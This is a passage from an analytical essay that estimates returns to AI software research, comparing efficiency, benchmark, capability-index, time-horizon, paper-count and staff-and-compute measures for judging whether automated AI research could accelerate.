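Chan and colleagues argue that a proper estimate of r should include both kinds of efficiency, since a lab benefits from better models as well as cheaper ones. They know of no accepted way to weigh one against the other.

At a minimum, a combined measure should stay the same when a lab merely trades training compute for inference compute. If using ten times as much training compute cuts the compute needed to run a model a hundredfold, training efficiency falls by one power of ten and inference efficiency rises by two. The changes cancel if training efficiency has twice the weight. Epoch AI shows that, at this exchange rate, a lab minimizes its total compute by using two-thirds of it for training and one-third for running models. Those shares are the weights needed, and the same holds for other exchange rates.

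So an analyst who knew how an efficient lab divided its compute could use the shares of compute as weights. Labs don't publish enough detail for this, and their shares would change if AI took over the research. Each technique in the table also has its own exchange rate, so weights that suit overtraining would be wrong for repeated attempts. The shares also don't determine how much a gain in the combined measure adds to research, which is what the exponent c measures.

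*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) takes a step towards a measure that combines training and inference compute. It uses scaling laws to choose a model's size, its training data and the number of attempts it makes at each problem, all within one compute budget. Overtraining then becomes the efficient choice, though it looks wasteful by training efficiency alone. A measure based on this approach would track the total compute needed for a given amount of work, but the result would depend on how much work the analyst assumed.

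### Whether many weak copies can replace a strong researcher

Inference efficiency measures how many copies of a model can be run, but many copies may be worth little if the model is weak. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Under the Jones law, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. Chan and colleagues also doubt that enough mediocre researchers could always replace one genius.

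The estimates for repeated attempts offer a partial test. When answers are easy to check, a model trained with a thousandth of the compute can match a stronger one by trying many times, at a million times the running cost. When answers are hard to check, repeated attempts can make up for only a tenfold gap in training compute. Some AI research, such as making a program run faster, is easy to check. But choosing which large experiment to run is hard to check, so extra copies of a model would help less with it.

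A weaker model can also reach the same score by reasoning for longer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models trained with 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the model trained with less compute needs 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times as many as the 111,300 the other needs. The difference in inference compute is probably smaller, since a model trained with less compute usually has fewer parameters and so uses less compute per token.

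This kind of substitution has limits. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* illustrates an expected pattern with invented data. At first, doubling the spending lets a model complete tasks twice as long, as it does for people. Beyond some length, which depends on the model, each further gain costs more and more. Better models are somewhat cheaper to run on a given task, and their costs also stay proportional to task length for longer tasks.

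If this pattern is right, the objection applies mainly to research beyond a model's proportional range. Within that range, a threefold efficiency gain provides about three times as much labour, apart from any duplication among copies. Inference efficiency is therefore a good measure of the workforce once models can do the research, but a poor predictor of when they will be able to, which is why Tadepalli treats capability as a separate output.

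Although the cost of reaching a fixed score fell, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that if better performance depends on more computation per copy, a lab can run fewer copies at once. In the earlier example, a chip that did the work of 10 researchers would do the work of about 3 if the new model used three times as much compute per task. A lab that always used its best model could therefore end up with fewer automated researchers per chip, even as inference efficiency improved at every fixed score.

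## Output measured by benchmarks, capability indices and task length

Falling costs measure how cheaply a model can match the performance of earlier models. Benchmark scores, capability indices and time horizons measure performance itself, so they also register new abilities, but they make it harder for the forecaster to choose a scale.

### Ceilings and apparent diminishing returns

The simplest metric of this kind is accuracy on a benchmark. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 95% in one year and to 97.5% in the next, while research effort doubles every two years. The annual gain in accuracy halves, from 5 percentage points to 2.5. But the error rate halves each year, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, which is steady exponential progress. The odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) grow almost as steadily.

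| Output metric | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth in log points | Fall in research productivity | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 95% | 97.5% | 0.05, then 0.03 | 66% | 0.12 |
| Inverse of the error rate | 10 | 20 | 40 | 0.69, then 0.69 | 29% | 2.0 |
| Odds of a correct answer | 9 | 19 | 39 | 0.75, then 0.72 | 32% | 2.1 |

The same test results give an r far below the threshold or well above it, depending on how output is measured. The low value comes from measuring output as accuracy, which can't exceed 100%. From a score of 97.5%, even a perfect model would raise accuracy by only 2.6% in relative terms, however much research went into it.

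Converting scores to odds removes the upper limit but makes the measure very sensitive to flaws in the test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that some benchmarks contain many errors, which puts the highest achievable score below 100%. If 2% of the answers in the key were wrong, a perfect model would score 98%. Measured against that ceiling, the log of the odds would rise by 1.04 in the first year and 1.82 in the second, so progress that had looked steady would appear to have sped up by three-quarters.

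### Benchmark gains in computer vision

In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) used odds as the output metric in a version of the Jones law. The growth of A is then the log of the proportional gain in accuracy plus the log of the proportional cut in error. In the first year of the example above, that is 0.05 + 0.69, or about 0.75. They collected 151 computer-vision models from 2012 to 2021, tested on ImageNet or on Microsoft COCO, which requires a model to find objects in photographs. They measured each model's improvement against the baseline models researchers used at the time.

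The study's two research inputs are the compute behind each model and the "human capital" of its authors. A neural network trained on 49,251 machine-learning publications estimated human capital. It compressed all its information about a paper's authors into one number, then used that number to predict citations and journal rank.

With both tasks pooled, 1% more compute was associated with 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human capital with about 0.3% faster progress. Doubling both inputs would therefore raise the rate of progress by only 34% to 39%, a strong stepping-on-toes effect. Compute accounts for a little over a third of the combined exponent, compared with the two-thirds that Ho and Whitfill assume. If labour's share of research were close to two-thirds, the compute bottleneck described earlier would require an r of about 1.5 instead of 3. The comparison is loose, however,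 because the study counts only the compute used for the published model, not the experiments that led to it. Besiroglu and colleagues also acknowledge that human capital has no natural unit, and stretching or compressing its scale would change its exponent.

The study gives no separate value for β, because a time term absorbs the effect of the existing stock of ideas. For image classification this term rises over time, which would mean that the same inputs produced slightly larger improvements in later years, the opposite of the effect fishing-out would have.

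If the odds are a fixed power of effective compute, measuring output by compute saved instead changes only β and r, not the exponents on the inputs or the percentage fall in research productivity. Suppose that ten times as much effective compute doubles the odds. The odds would then grow 30% as fast as effective compute, and Epoch AI's r of 1.4 for computer vision would become 0.42. Benchmark data can therefore show whether research is becoming less productive, at least on the odds scale, without showing whether r is above or below the threshold.

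### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Most benchmarks are informative for only a few years. A new one may be so hard that every model scores near zero, and a few years later the best models all score near the ceiling. The ECI joins many benchmarks into one long series. Ho and colleagues describe the method, which assumes that

score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

The log odds of a correct answer are s(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is the benchmark's slope, which is high if its questions are all about equally hard. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

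The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and finds the values of C, D and s that best reproduce them. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. The fit gives GPT-4 a C of 1.60 and GPT-5 a C of 2.65. That improvement would raise the score from 83% to 93% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and from 31% to 79% on one with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2. Progress would therefore seem slow to someone who followed only the first benchmark and very fast to someone who followed only the second.

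The benchmark scores don't determine the zero point or the unit of the capability scale. Adding 10 to every C and D leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues set the zero point and unit by convention, giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public version of the index uses a different convention, so OpenAI's o3 scores 42% higher than GPT-4o on the paper's scale (2.51 against 1.77) but only 17% higher on the public one (149 against 127).

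The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. A single number also can't show that a model is strong in one field and weak in another. Anthropic's Claude models do better than the index predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A lab that concentrated on automating research might therefore improve faster at research than on the index.

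### Removing compute from the index

Frontier models gained 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Part of that gain came from larger training runs. To separate it from software progress, Ho and colleagues assume that

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimate k from families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Within such a family b is constant, so any difference in capability must come from compute. Three generations of Meta's Llama models give an average k of 0.168, which means that ten times as much compute adds 0.39 units. Subtracting the effect of compute from each frontier model leaves b, which rose by 0.30 units a year. Tadepalli reports the matching figure for compute as 0.27, so software accounts for slightly more than half of the growth.

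Dividing the rise in b by k gives the compute saved, which is 1.77 log points a year. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year. The 2024 study of language models found a rate of 0.99, so for the same research input, r would be 1.8 times as high with this estimate. One possible reason for the higher rate is that the index includes improvements made after pretraining.

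The estimate of k is weak, though, because each family contains only four models. The Llama 2 family gives a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly saving, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and a twentyfold saving. A lower k increases the estimated saving both by attributing less of the past growth to compute, which leaves more for software, and by making each unit of software progress equivalent to more compute. Across the three families, the yearly saving could be anything from nothing to 50-fold. In units of the index, the range for software is 0.1 to 0.5 a year, which is narrower because it doesn't involve dividing by k.

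### Task length as a unit of capability

METR's time horizon uses a similar model but replaces difficulty with something people can measure directly. According to *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), METR developed it partly because accuracy has a ceiling and so can't show whether growth is exponential. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each. METR (2026) fits

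log-odds of success = s × (ln h − ln t)

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon and s determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero and the model succeeds half the time. The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. At 80% it is h × (1/4)^(1/s), so a model with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours.

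A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time on average. Length is measured by how long people take, and AI models usually finish the same tasks several times faster. A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeds on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

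Unlike the ECI, hours have a true zero, so percentage growth is meaningful. The frontier horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 (95% interval 162 to 223) and has doubled every 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). In log points, those rates are 1.29 and 1.93 a year. Tadepalli converts them into growth in the share of research tasks that AI can do.

Task length has a true zero, but a doubling may represent more capability at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises roughly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold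 increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so frontier models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range after its release in March 2023, about when the doubling time shortened. Some of the faster growth may therefore have come from moving to longer tasks that were only slightly harder. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

### The software share of the time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, separate software from compute in much the same way as Ho and colleagues do for the ECI. They treat the horizon as a function of effective compute, so that

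growth of horizon = e × (growth of compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

where e is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more effective compute. To estimate e, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and got 0.454, so twice the compute makes the horizon 37% longer. They then divided the growth of the horizon by e and subtracted the growth of compute. Algorithmic efficiency comes out at 1.27 log points a year, or about 3.5-fold, with a 95% interval of 0.67 to 3.61.

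Training compute for frontier models grew 4.5-fold a year, or 1.50 log points. Software's share of the growth is therefore 1.27/(1.27 + 1.50), or 0.46, and the interval for efficiency implies a range of 0.31 to 0.71. Tadepalli compares this with a share of 0.52 from the ECI and 0.40 from the older estimate of pretraining efficiency. These figures are not fully independent, because the ECI and horizon estimates both rely on Llama 3.1 to estimate how much compute helps.

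Tadepalli applies the 0.46 share to the trend since 2023, which gives software progress of 0.89 log points a year, enough on its own to double the horizon every 285 days. But this assumes that software's share stayed the same when the trend sped up. If compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year and e stayed at 0.454, compute contributed 0.68 log points a year in both periods. Software would then have contributed 0.61 log points a year over 2019–2025 and 1.25 since 2023, raising its share from 47% to 65%. The 1.25 estimate is 40% higher than Tadepalli's 0.89, and would raise r by the same percentage.

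The calculation removes only the effect of training compute, but models since OpenAI's o1 have also used more compute to answer each question. Any gain from that extra compute would count as software progress here. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, lists this increase in compute per answer among the things that could change the time-horizon trend.

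The other problem is that 0.46 is a share of past growth and doesn't predict what would happen if compute stopped growing. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic research, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of algorithms, and the horizon grows half as fast. If compute stopped growing, software progress would slow towards zero, so the model rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. A forecaster who takes 0.46 from the model but assumes that software progress can continue with fixed compute is rejecting the model's theory of research, though the arithmetic of the split doesn't depend on that theory.

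### One year of software progress on three scales

The ECI and the time horizon measure much the same thing. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their index predicts the logarithm of METR's horizon well (R² = 0.85), and that each additional unit on the index corresponds to a horizon about 40 times longer (e^3.69). At the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year, the horizon would double roughly every four months, close to METR's own figure since 2023.

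The same software progress, 0.30 units a year, can therefore be expressed in three output metrics. The first is the exponential of the index. The second is the time horizon, whose growth is 0.30 multiplied by 3.69, and the third is training efficiency, whose growth is 0.30 divided by 0.168. The last column assumes that research effort doubles every year.

| Output metric | Software progress in log points a year | r |
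|---|---|---|
| Exponential of the index | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Time horizon | 1.10 | 1.6 |
| Training compute saved | 1.77 | 2.6 |

All three metrics describe the same models, but the resulting estimates of r differ sixfold and fall on both sides of 1. Each metric has its own exponent c, which would offset these differences, but its value is unknown. For the task-length horizon, c depends on how much more research a lab gets from models that can do tasks twice as long.

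### Whether the tasks are representative

METR's suite contains about 230 tasks, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in a model's horizon, often a factor of two in either direction. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a horizon of about 12 hours on the full suite. Excluding the tasks METR has published lowers it to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on five public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them.

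The longest tasks also have the least reliable lengths. Professionals rarely complete them, so METR often relies on estimates. Of the 31 tasks that Tadepalli counts with estimated lengths of eight hours or more, only five have measured times. METR reckons that about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks at the top of the range probably include many with overestimated lengths, which would inflate the best models' horizons. METR's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Replacing the fitted curve with reasonable alternatives lowers recent horizons by up to 35%.

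Errors like these have a limited effect on estimates of r, because an error that doubled every horizon would leave the growth rate unchanged. An error that affects only the newest models changes the trend only slightly over a long period. At one doubling every 131 days, the horizon doubles more than eight times in three years. Lowering only the final value by 30% removes about half a doubling and lengthens the doubling time to 140 days. Over a single year, the same correction would lengthen it to about 161 days, so estimates of the most recent changes in pace are the least reliable.

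The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) supports the same conclusion. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts that failed. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. It remains untested whether METR assigned stronger professionals to harder tasks, which would make those tasks seem shorter than they are and the measured trend too slow.

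The kind of task is a more serious concern than the length. METR selects tasks that a person can understand without background knowledge and that a program can score. Real research involves unclear goals and results that take months to judge. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. This gap wouldn't affect r if performance on messy tasks started lower but improved at the same rate. However, reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so performance on messy tasks could improve more slowly.

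METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it stopped updating its original chart in May 2026 after adding an early version of Claude Mythos. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was its next major update and appeared in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did poorly on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

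Data from inside AI companies may better reflect horizons in real research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes the 80%-success horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own work and compares them with horizons extrapolated from the ECI. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If these ratios were constant over time, they would leave r unchanged. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October 2026. If that continued, the benchmark trend would overstate r for the work that a software intelligence explosion would have to automate. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, though, and Naam uses an extrapolation for the comparison, not METR's measurements.

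### Whether progress has sped up since 2024

Raw accuracy can't show whether progress has sped up, because scores on any one benchmark seem to rise faster as models reach its middle range and slower as they near the ceiling. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the frontier of ECI scores and found that the best fit had a break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. In METR's task-length data, growth since 2023 is 1.5 times the average for 2019–2025. That average includes the faster years, so the increase over the earlier rate must be larger than 1.5 times.

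Removing compute's contribution makes both accelerations larger. If compute contributed the same amount in each period, the entire increase must come from software.

| Measure | Earlier growth a year | Later growth a year | Ratio | Ratio with compute removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, before and after April 2024 | 0.35 units | 0.69 units | 1.95 | 5.1 |
| Time horizon, 2019–2025 and since 2023 | 1.29 log points | 1.93 log points | 1.5 | 2.0 |

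The ratio of 5.1 is fragile because it comes from subtracting 0.27 units for compute from an earlier rate of only 0.35. With the k from Llama 3.1 the ratio would be about 3, and with the k from Llama 2 it would be about 12. The break itself is also uncertain. When Ho and colleagues ran their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They had also decided to count only a doubling of the rate as an acceleration, and the 1.95-fold increase falls just short of that.

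Reasoning models are the most likely cause of a break around 2024, since every model that advanced the index's frontier after October 2024 was one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* warns that gains from training models to act as agents could be a one-time boost, in which case growth would slow again once labs had used up the easy improvements. Such an acceleration doesn't show that r is above 1. In the Jones law, progress also speeds up when research effort grows faster, and a single large discovery can temporarily raise the growth rate at any value of r.

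A later acceleration is harder to attribute to reasoning models, because it began after labs had widely adopted them. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the AECI index, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thinks help from AI probably caused much of the acceleration but has no decisive evidence. If compute supplied half of the earlier growth and its contribution stayed the same, software progress would have sped up 2.8-fold. If Anthropic's training compute also grew faster over that period, the software figure would be lower.

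## Papers, researchers and compute as measures of research

Most AI benchmarks cover only a few years, but researchers have published AI papers for decades. Some analysts therefore use the number of papers to measure long-run progress. Others use it to measure effort, since more papers usually mean that more people are working on AI. A rise in the number of papers raises the estimate of r if papers are the output and lowers it if they are the input.

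### Papers as the output

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, compared six output metrics over up to five decades. The first five are the number of AI papers per year, the number of AI patents per year, and the best results in image classification, language modelling and computer chess. The sixth is an index they built from 8,858 task-dataset combinations. It rises both when models set new records and when researchers introduce new tests, so it partly measures how active the field is.

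To compare the six metrics, they put each on a logarithmic scale, shifted it up or down to line up with the others, and labelled the axis in papers per year. Shifting a logarithm only changes the unit, so each metric keeps its own growth rate, and the shared axis doesn't equate a gain in chess with a number of papers. For chess, they divided the engines' ratings by 400 and treated the result as a logarithm. Dividing by 200 would have doubled both the growth rate and r.

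They then tested whether a simple production function could reproduce all six:

Y = P·K^α·L^(1−α)

Y is the output in a given year and P is research productivity, which has a constant average for each metric. K is the stock of computing power in the US, and L is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts working there. Douglas and Verstyuk based α on how the value produced by American research firms is divided, instead of fitting it to the AI data. About 80% of that value went to employees in 2017, and they assigned the remaining 20% to computing.

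Computing power doubled about every two years. With an α of 0.20, that growth alone would double output every ten years, which is how fast papers and patents grew over the full period. The function accounts for 88% of the variation in papers and 93% of the variation in patents. These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because any two series that rise steadily for decades will fit each other well. Growth in the number of researchers should have raised output further, and papers did fall short of the function's predictions in the last decade.

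The benchmarks and the index fit less well, at 66% to 79%. They doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, so for the same research input they would give an r three or four times as high as papers do. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that their measure of computing power is partly responsible, because it assumes that AI research always used the same share of the country's computers. The chipmaker Nvidia's revenue rose from the equivalent of 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022, which suggests that AI research's share of computers rose quickly. If K had grown as fast as the compute used to train leading models, which doubled every six months from 2010 to 2022, the function would predict that output doubled every 2.5 years, which matches the index but no longer fits papers.

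Paper counts and benchmark records also don't match as measures of output, because the number of papers in a year is a flow, while a benchmark record is a level that builds up over time. If a recession cut the number of researchers and computers, fewer papers might appear, but the best chess engine would play as well as before. Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge that, under their function, this unchanged performance with fewer inputs would have to be attributed to a rise in productivity.

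### Why papers give returns near 1

Douglas and Verstyuk justify their approach partly by assuming that each scientist makes discoveries at a constant rate. That assumption almost fixes the value of r in advance. If A is the cumulative number of papers and each unit of research produces a constant number of papers, r is 1, as it was for patents.

More generally, if papers and researchers both grow steadily, the growth-ratio method gives

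r = 1 + (growth of papers per researcher)/(growth of researchers)

If the number of researchers grows by 7% a year and each researcher's output rises by 1% a year, r is about 1.14. r can move far from 1 only if researchers start publishing much more or much less than they used to. How much they publish depends on habits and career incentives as well as on how hard ideas are to find.

A count of papers also ignores how much each one contributes. Suppose 1,000 papers appear in one year and 2,000 in the next, while training efficiency triples each year. Tripling is 1.1 log points, so the average paper improves efficiency by 0.11% in the first year and 0.055% in the second. Ideas that improve efficiency by a given percentage have become twice as hard to find, but the number of papers per researcher may not have changed. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer counts as one paper, even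 though Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352 at 2023 scale.

Language models have made paper counts harder to interpret. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that the yearly number of papers on the preprint server arXiv had grown fastest in AI. Titles and abstracts in that field have become more alike since November 2022. Papers don't seem to contain more results than before, judging by their figures, tables and theorems. Output per author has risen, but mostly because more people share the credit for each paper.

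Patents have similar faults as a measure of AI progress. The number of patents doubled every ten years over the full period that Douglas and Verstyuk studied, but since 2012 it has grown about as fast as the benchmarks. An r based on patents would therefore depend heavily on the starting year. Companies also decide what to patent for commercial and legal reasons, and can keep their best methods secret.

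### Papers as the input

Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers as the research input. They measured output with existing estimates of training efficiency in language models and computer vision, and a similar efficiency measure for reinforcement learning. They counted the papers in each field with OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. For language models, they included papers that the catalogue labels as both natural language processing and deep learning.

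Bayesian estimation, which combines the data with prior assumptions about the parameters, gave an r of 1.89 for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision, r was 1.26, and the central estimate for reinforcement learning was also above 1. Taken at face value, these estimates are evidence that progress would accelerate once AI does the research.

Counting papers instead of people has the advantage of giving productive researchers more weight. But the measure leaves out people who train models and never publish, and it does not count experimental compute separately. It is also sensitive to changes in publishing. By the growth-ratio method, an r of 1.89 corresponds to papers growing by 0.58 log points a year. If writing tools raised that growth to 0.70 without extra research, r would fall to about 1.6.

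A count of papers also has to include the research that produced the software. Language models use "residual connections", which let information skip layers of a network, and that idea draws heavily on work in computer vision. Economists call such borrowing a spillover. Counting only language papers leaves out this vision research, but adding every vision paper would include a lot of work that never helped language models. Ho and Whitfill see no clear way to decide which papers to include.

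Leaving out some research doesn't necessarily bias r, because the growth-ratio method uses only the growth rate of the input. If the numbers of vision and language papers grow at the same rate, leaving out the vision papers doesn't change r. If the omitted research grew more slowly than the rest, the measured input grows too fast and r comes out too low, and if it grew faster, r comes out too high. Douglas and Verstyuk have this problem on a larger scale, because they compare American researchers and computers with a database of papers from around the world. Their estimate avoids this bias only if research outside the US grew at the same pace as research inside it.

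### Staff and compute as the input

Ho and Whitfill also measured research input directly, using OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew by 0.85 log points a year and spending on compute by 1.3. To combine the two, Ho and Whitfill needed to know how much each contributes to research.

They inferred this from OpenAI's budget. If a company can move money freely between staff and compute, it will keep doing so until an extra dollar helps equally in either use. At that point, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which gives compute a share of 59%. Counting only research staff, adding their equity and including a broader set of research costs raises it to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill used the average of the two, about two-thirds, so research input grew by

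(1/3 × 0.85) + (2/3 × 1.3) = 0.28 + 0.87 = 1.15 log points a year

Software progress was about 1.1 log points a year, which means training efficiency tripled annually, so r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. The same output now gives an r just below the threshold instead of almost twice it. Counting only staff or only compute gives values between these two or below both.

| Research input for language models | Input growth in log points a year | r |
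|---|---|---|
| Papers | about 0.58 | 1.89 |
| OpenAI staff only | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| OpenAI staff and compute | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| OpenAI compute only | 1.3 | 0.85 |

This approach assumes that software progress was steady and that OpenAI's own research produced it. But OpenAI also uses ideas from universities and other companies. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has grown more slowly than research at the leading labs, because companies own a rising share of the largest computing clusters and produce a rising share of notable models. If outside research made up half of the effective effort and grew by only 0.3 log points a year, total input would grow by about 0.73 log points a year and r would be 1.5. Outside ideas may matter less than that, however, because academics can rarely test whether their methods work at the scale of a frontier model.

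Headcounts also leave out the work that AI does. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, people working on OpenAI's coding tool Codex completed very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025, and on about 8% a year later. Nobody knows how much extra research that represents. If AI made each employee 30% more productive over a year, labour would grow by 1.11 log points instead of 0.85. Labour has a weight of only a third, so r would fall slightly, from 0.96 to 0.89.

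The compute figure measures spending, so it understates the growth of computing power if chips get cheaper. If a dollar bought 30% more computing each year, compute would have grown by about 1.56 log points and r would be 0.83. For more recent spending, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that compute spending rises threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Using these rates, with everything else unchanged, gives an r of 1.08 for OpenAI and 0.91 for Anthropic. Both companies also use much of their compute to serve customers, which contributes little to research.

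The largest revision so far is to the output measure. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho estimated software progress at about tenfold a year when improvements after pretraining are included, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Tenfold is 2.3 log points, which would raise r from 0.96 to 2.0, with an interval of 0.6 to 3.4. Ho writes that the new rate should raise estimates of r several-fold, but the growth-ratio method only doubles them because it uses logarithms. Ho is unsure whether progress was this fast before companies began investing heavily in later stages of training.

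The same essay gives a reason to lower r that Chan and colleagues also raise. Some algorithms save more compute in larger training runs, so part of the measured progress may have come from scale instead of research. If that part were a third, the estimate of r would fall from 2.0 to about 1.3.

### Correcting for fixed compute

An r of 0.96 or 1.89 describes what happens when all research inputs grow, but a software intelligence explosion holds compute fixed. Ho and Whitfill correct for this by writing research input as

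I = K^ε·L^(1−ε)

where K is experimental compute, L is labour, and ε is the elasticity for compute. Once AI does the research, L rises in proportion to A while K stays the same, so I rises in proportion to A^(1−ε). The exponent c is therefore 1 − ε, which is labour's share, and progress accelerates only if r × (1 − ε) is greater than 1.

If ε is two-thirds, doubling the number of automated researchers raises research input by only 26%. The corrected estimates of returns are 0.32 for the estimate based on staff and compute, 0.42 for computer vision and 0.63 for language models with papers as input. All are below 1, though the upper end of the interval for language models falls only from 3.21 to 1.07.

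ε has little effect on r before the correction but a large effect afterwards. The table compares OpenAI's budget shares with the 0.20 that Douglas and Verstyuk took from American research firms.

| Basis for compute's share | ε | r from staff and compute | After correction | r from papers, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US research firms | 0.20 | 1.17 | 0.94 | 1.51 |
| OpenAI salaries and research compute | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
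| Ho and Whitfill's average | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| OpenAI, adjusted costs | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

An AI lab spends more of its budget on computers than the average research firm does, so 0.20 is probably too low. But budget shares equal elasticities only if companies can buy as much of each input as they want at a steady price. A lab that cannot find enough good researchers spends less on them than it would like, so its budget share understates the importance of labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists the division of research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI models as one of the biggest unknowns that companies could resolve by publishing data.

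The correction also assumes that software progress doesn't reduce the compute needed for experiments. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model, a lab with fixed hardware can run twice as many experiments of the same quality. If it can also run twice as many automated researchers, both inputs double, and the threshold goes back to r = 1. If the compute needed per experiment fell only half as fast as the compute needed per automated researcher, in logarithmic terms, c would be two-thirds instead of one-third, and the 1.89 would become 1.26 instead of 0.63.

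This argument is strongest for experiments that stay the same size. Labs have usually used efficiency gains to train larger models, and testing an idea for a larger model takes a larger experiment. An automated lab could stop enlarging its models for a while, but it would then have to find improvements that don't depend on scale.

### Whether labour can replace experiments

Multiplying r by labour's share is correct only in the intermediate case, where each input has a fixed elasticity. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tests that assumption by estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. In the intermediate case, σ is 1. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a lack of compute, but if it is below 1, compute eventually limits what any amount of labour can achieve.

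Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants to do research as cheaply as possible should choose its inputs so that

ln(K/H) = constant + σ·ln(w/p)

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is their wage and p is the price of compute. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages and σ is 2, the company will use four times as much compute per employee. If σ is 0, it will use the same amount as before because it needs the two in fixed proportions.

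This equation gave an estimate of 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs had responded by using much more of it per employee. This suggests that labour and compute substitute easily for each other, and that the threshold therefore stays at r = 1 and no correction is needed.

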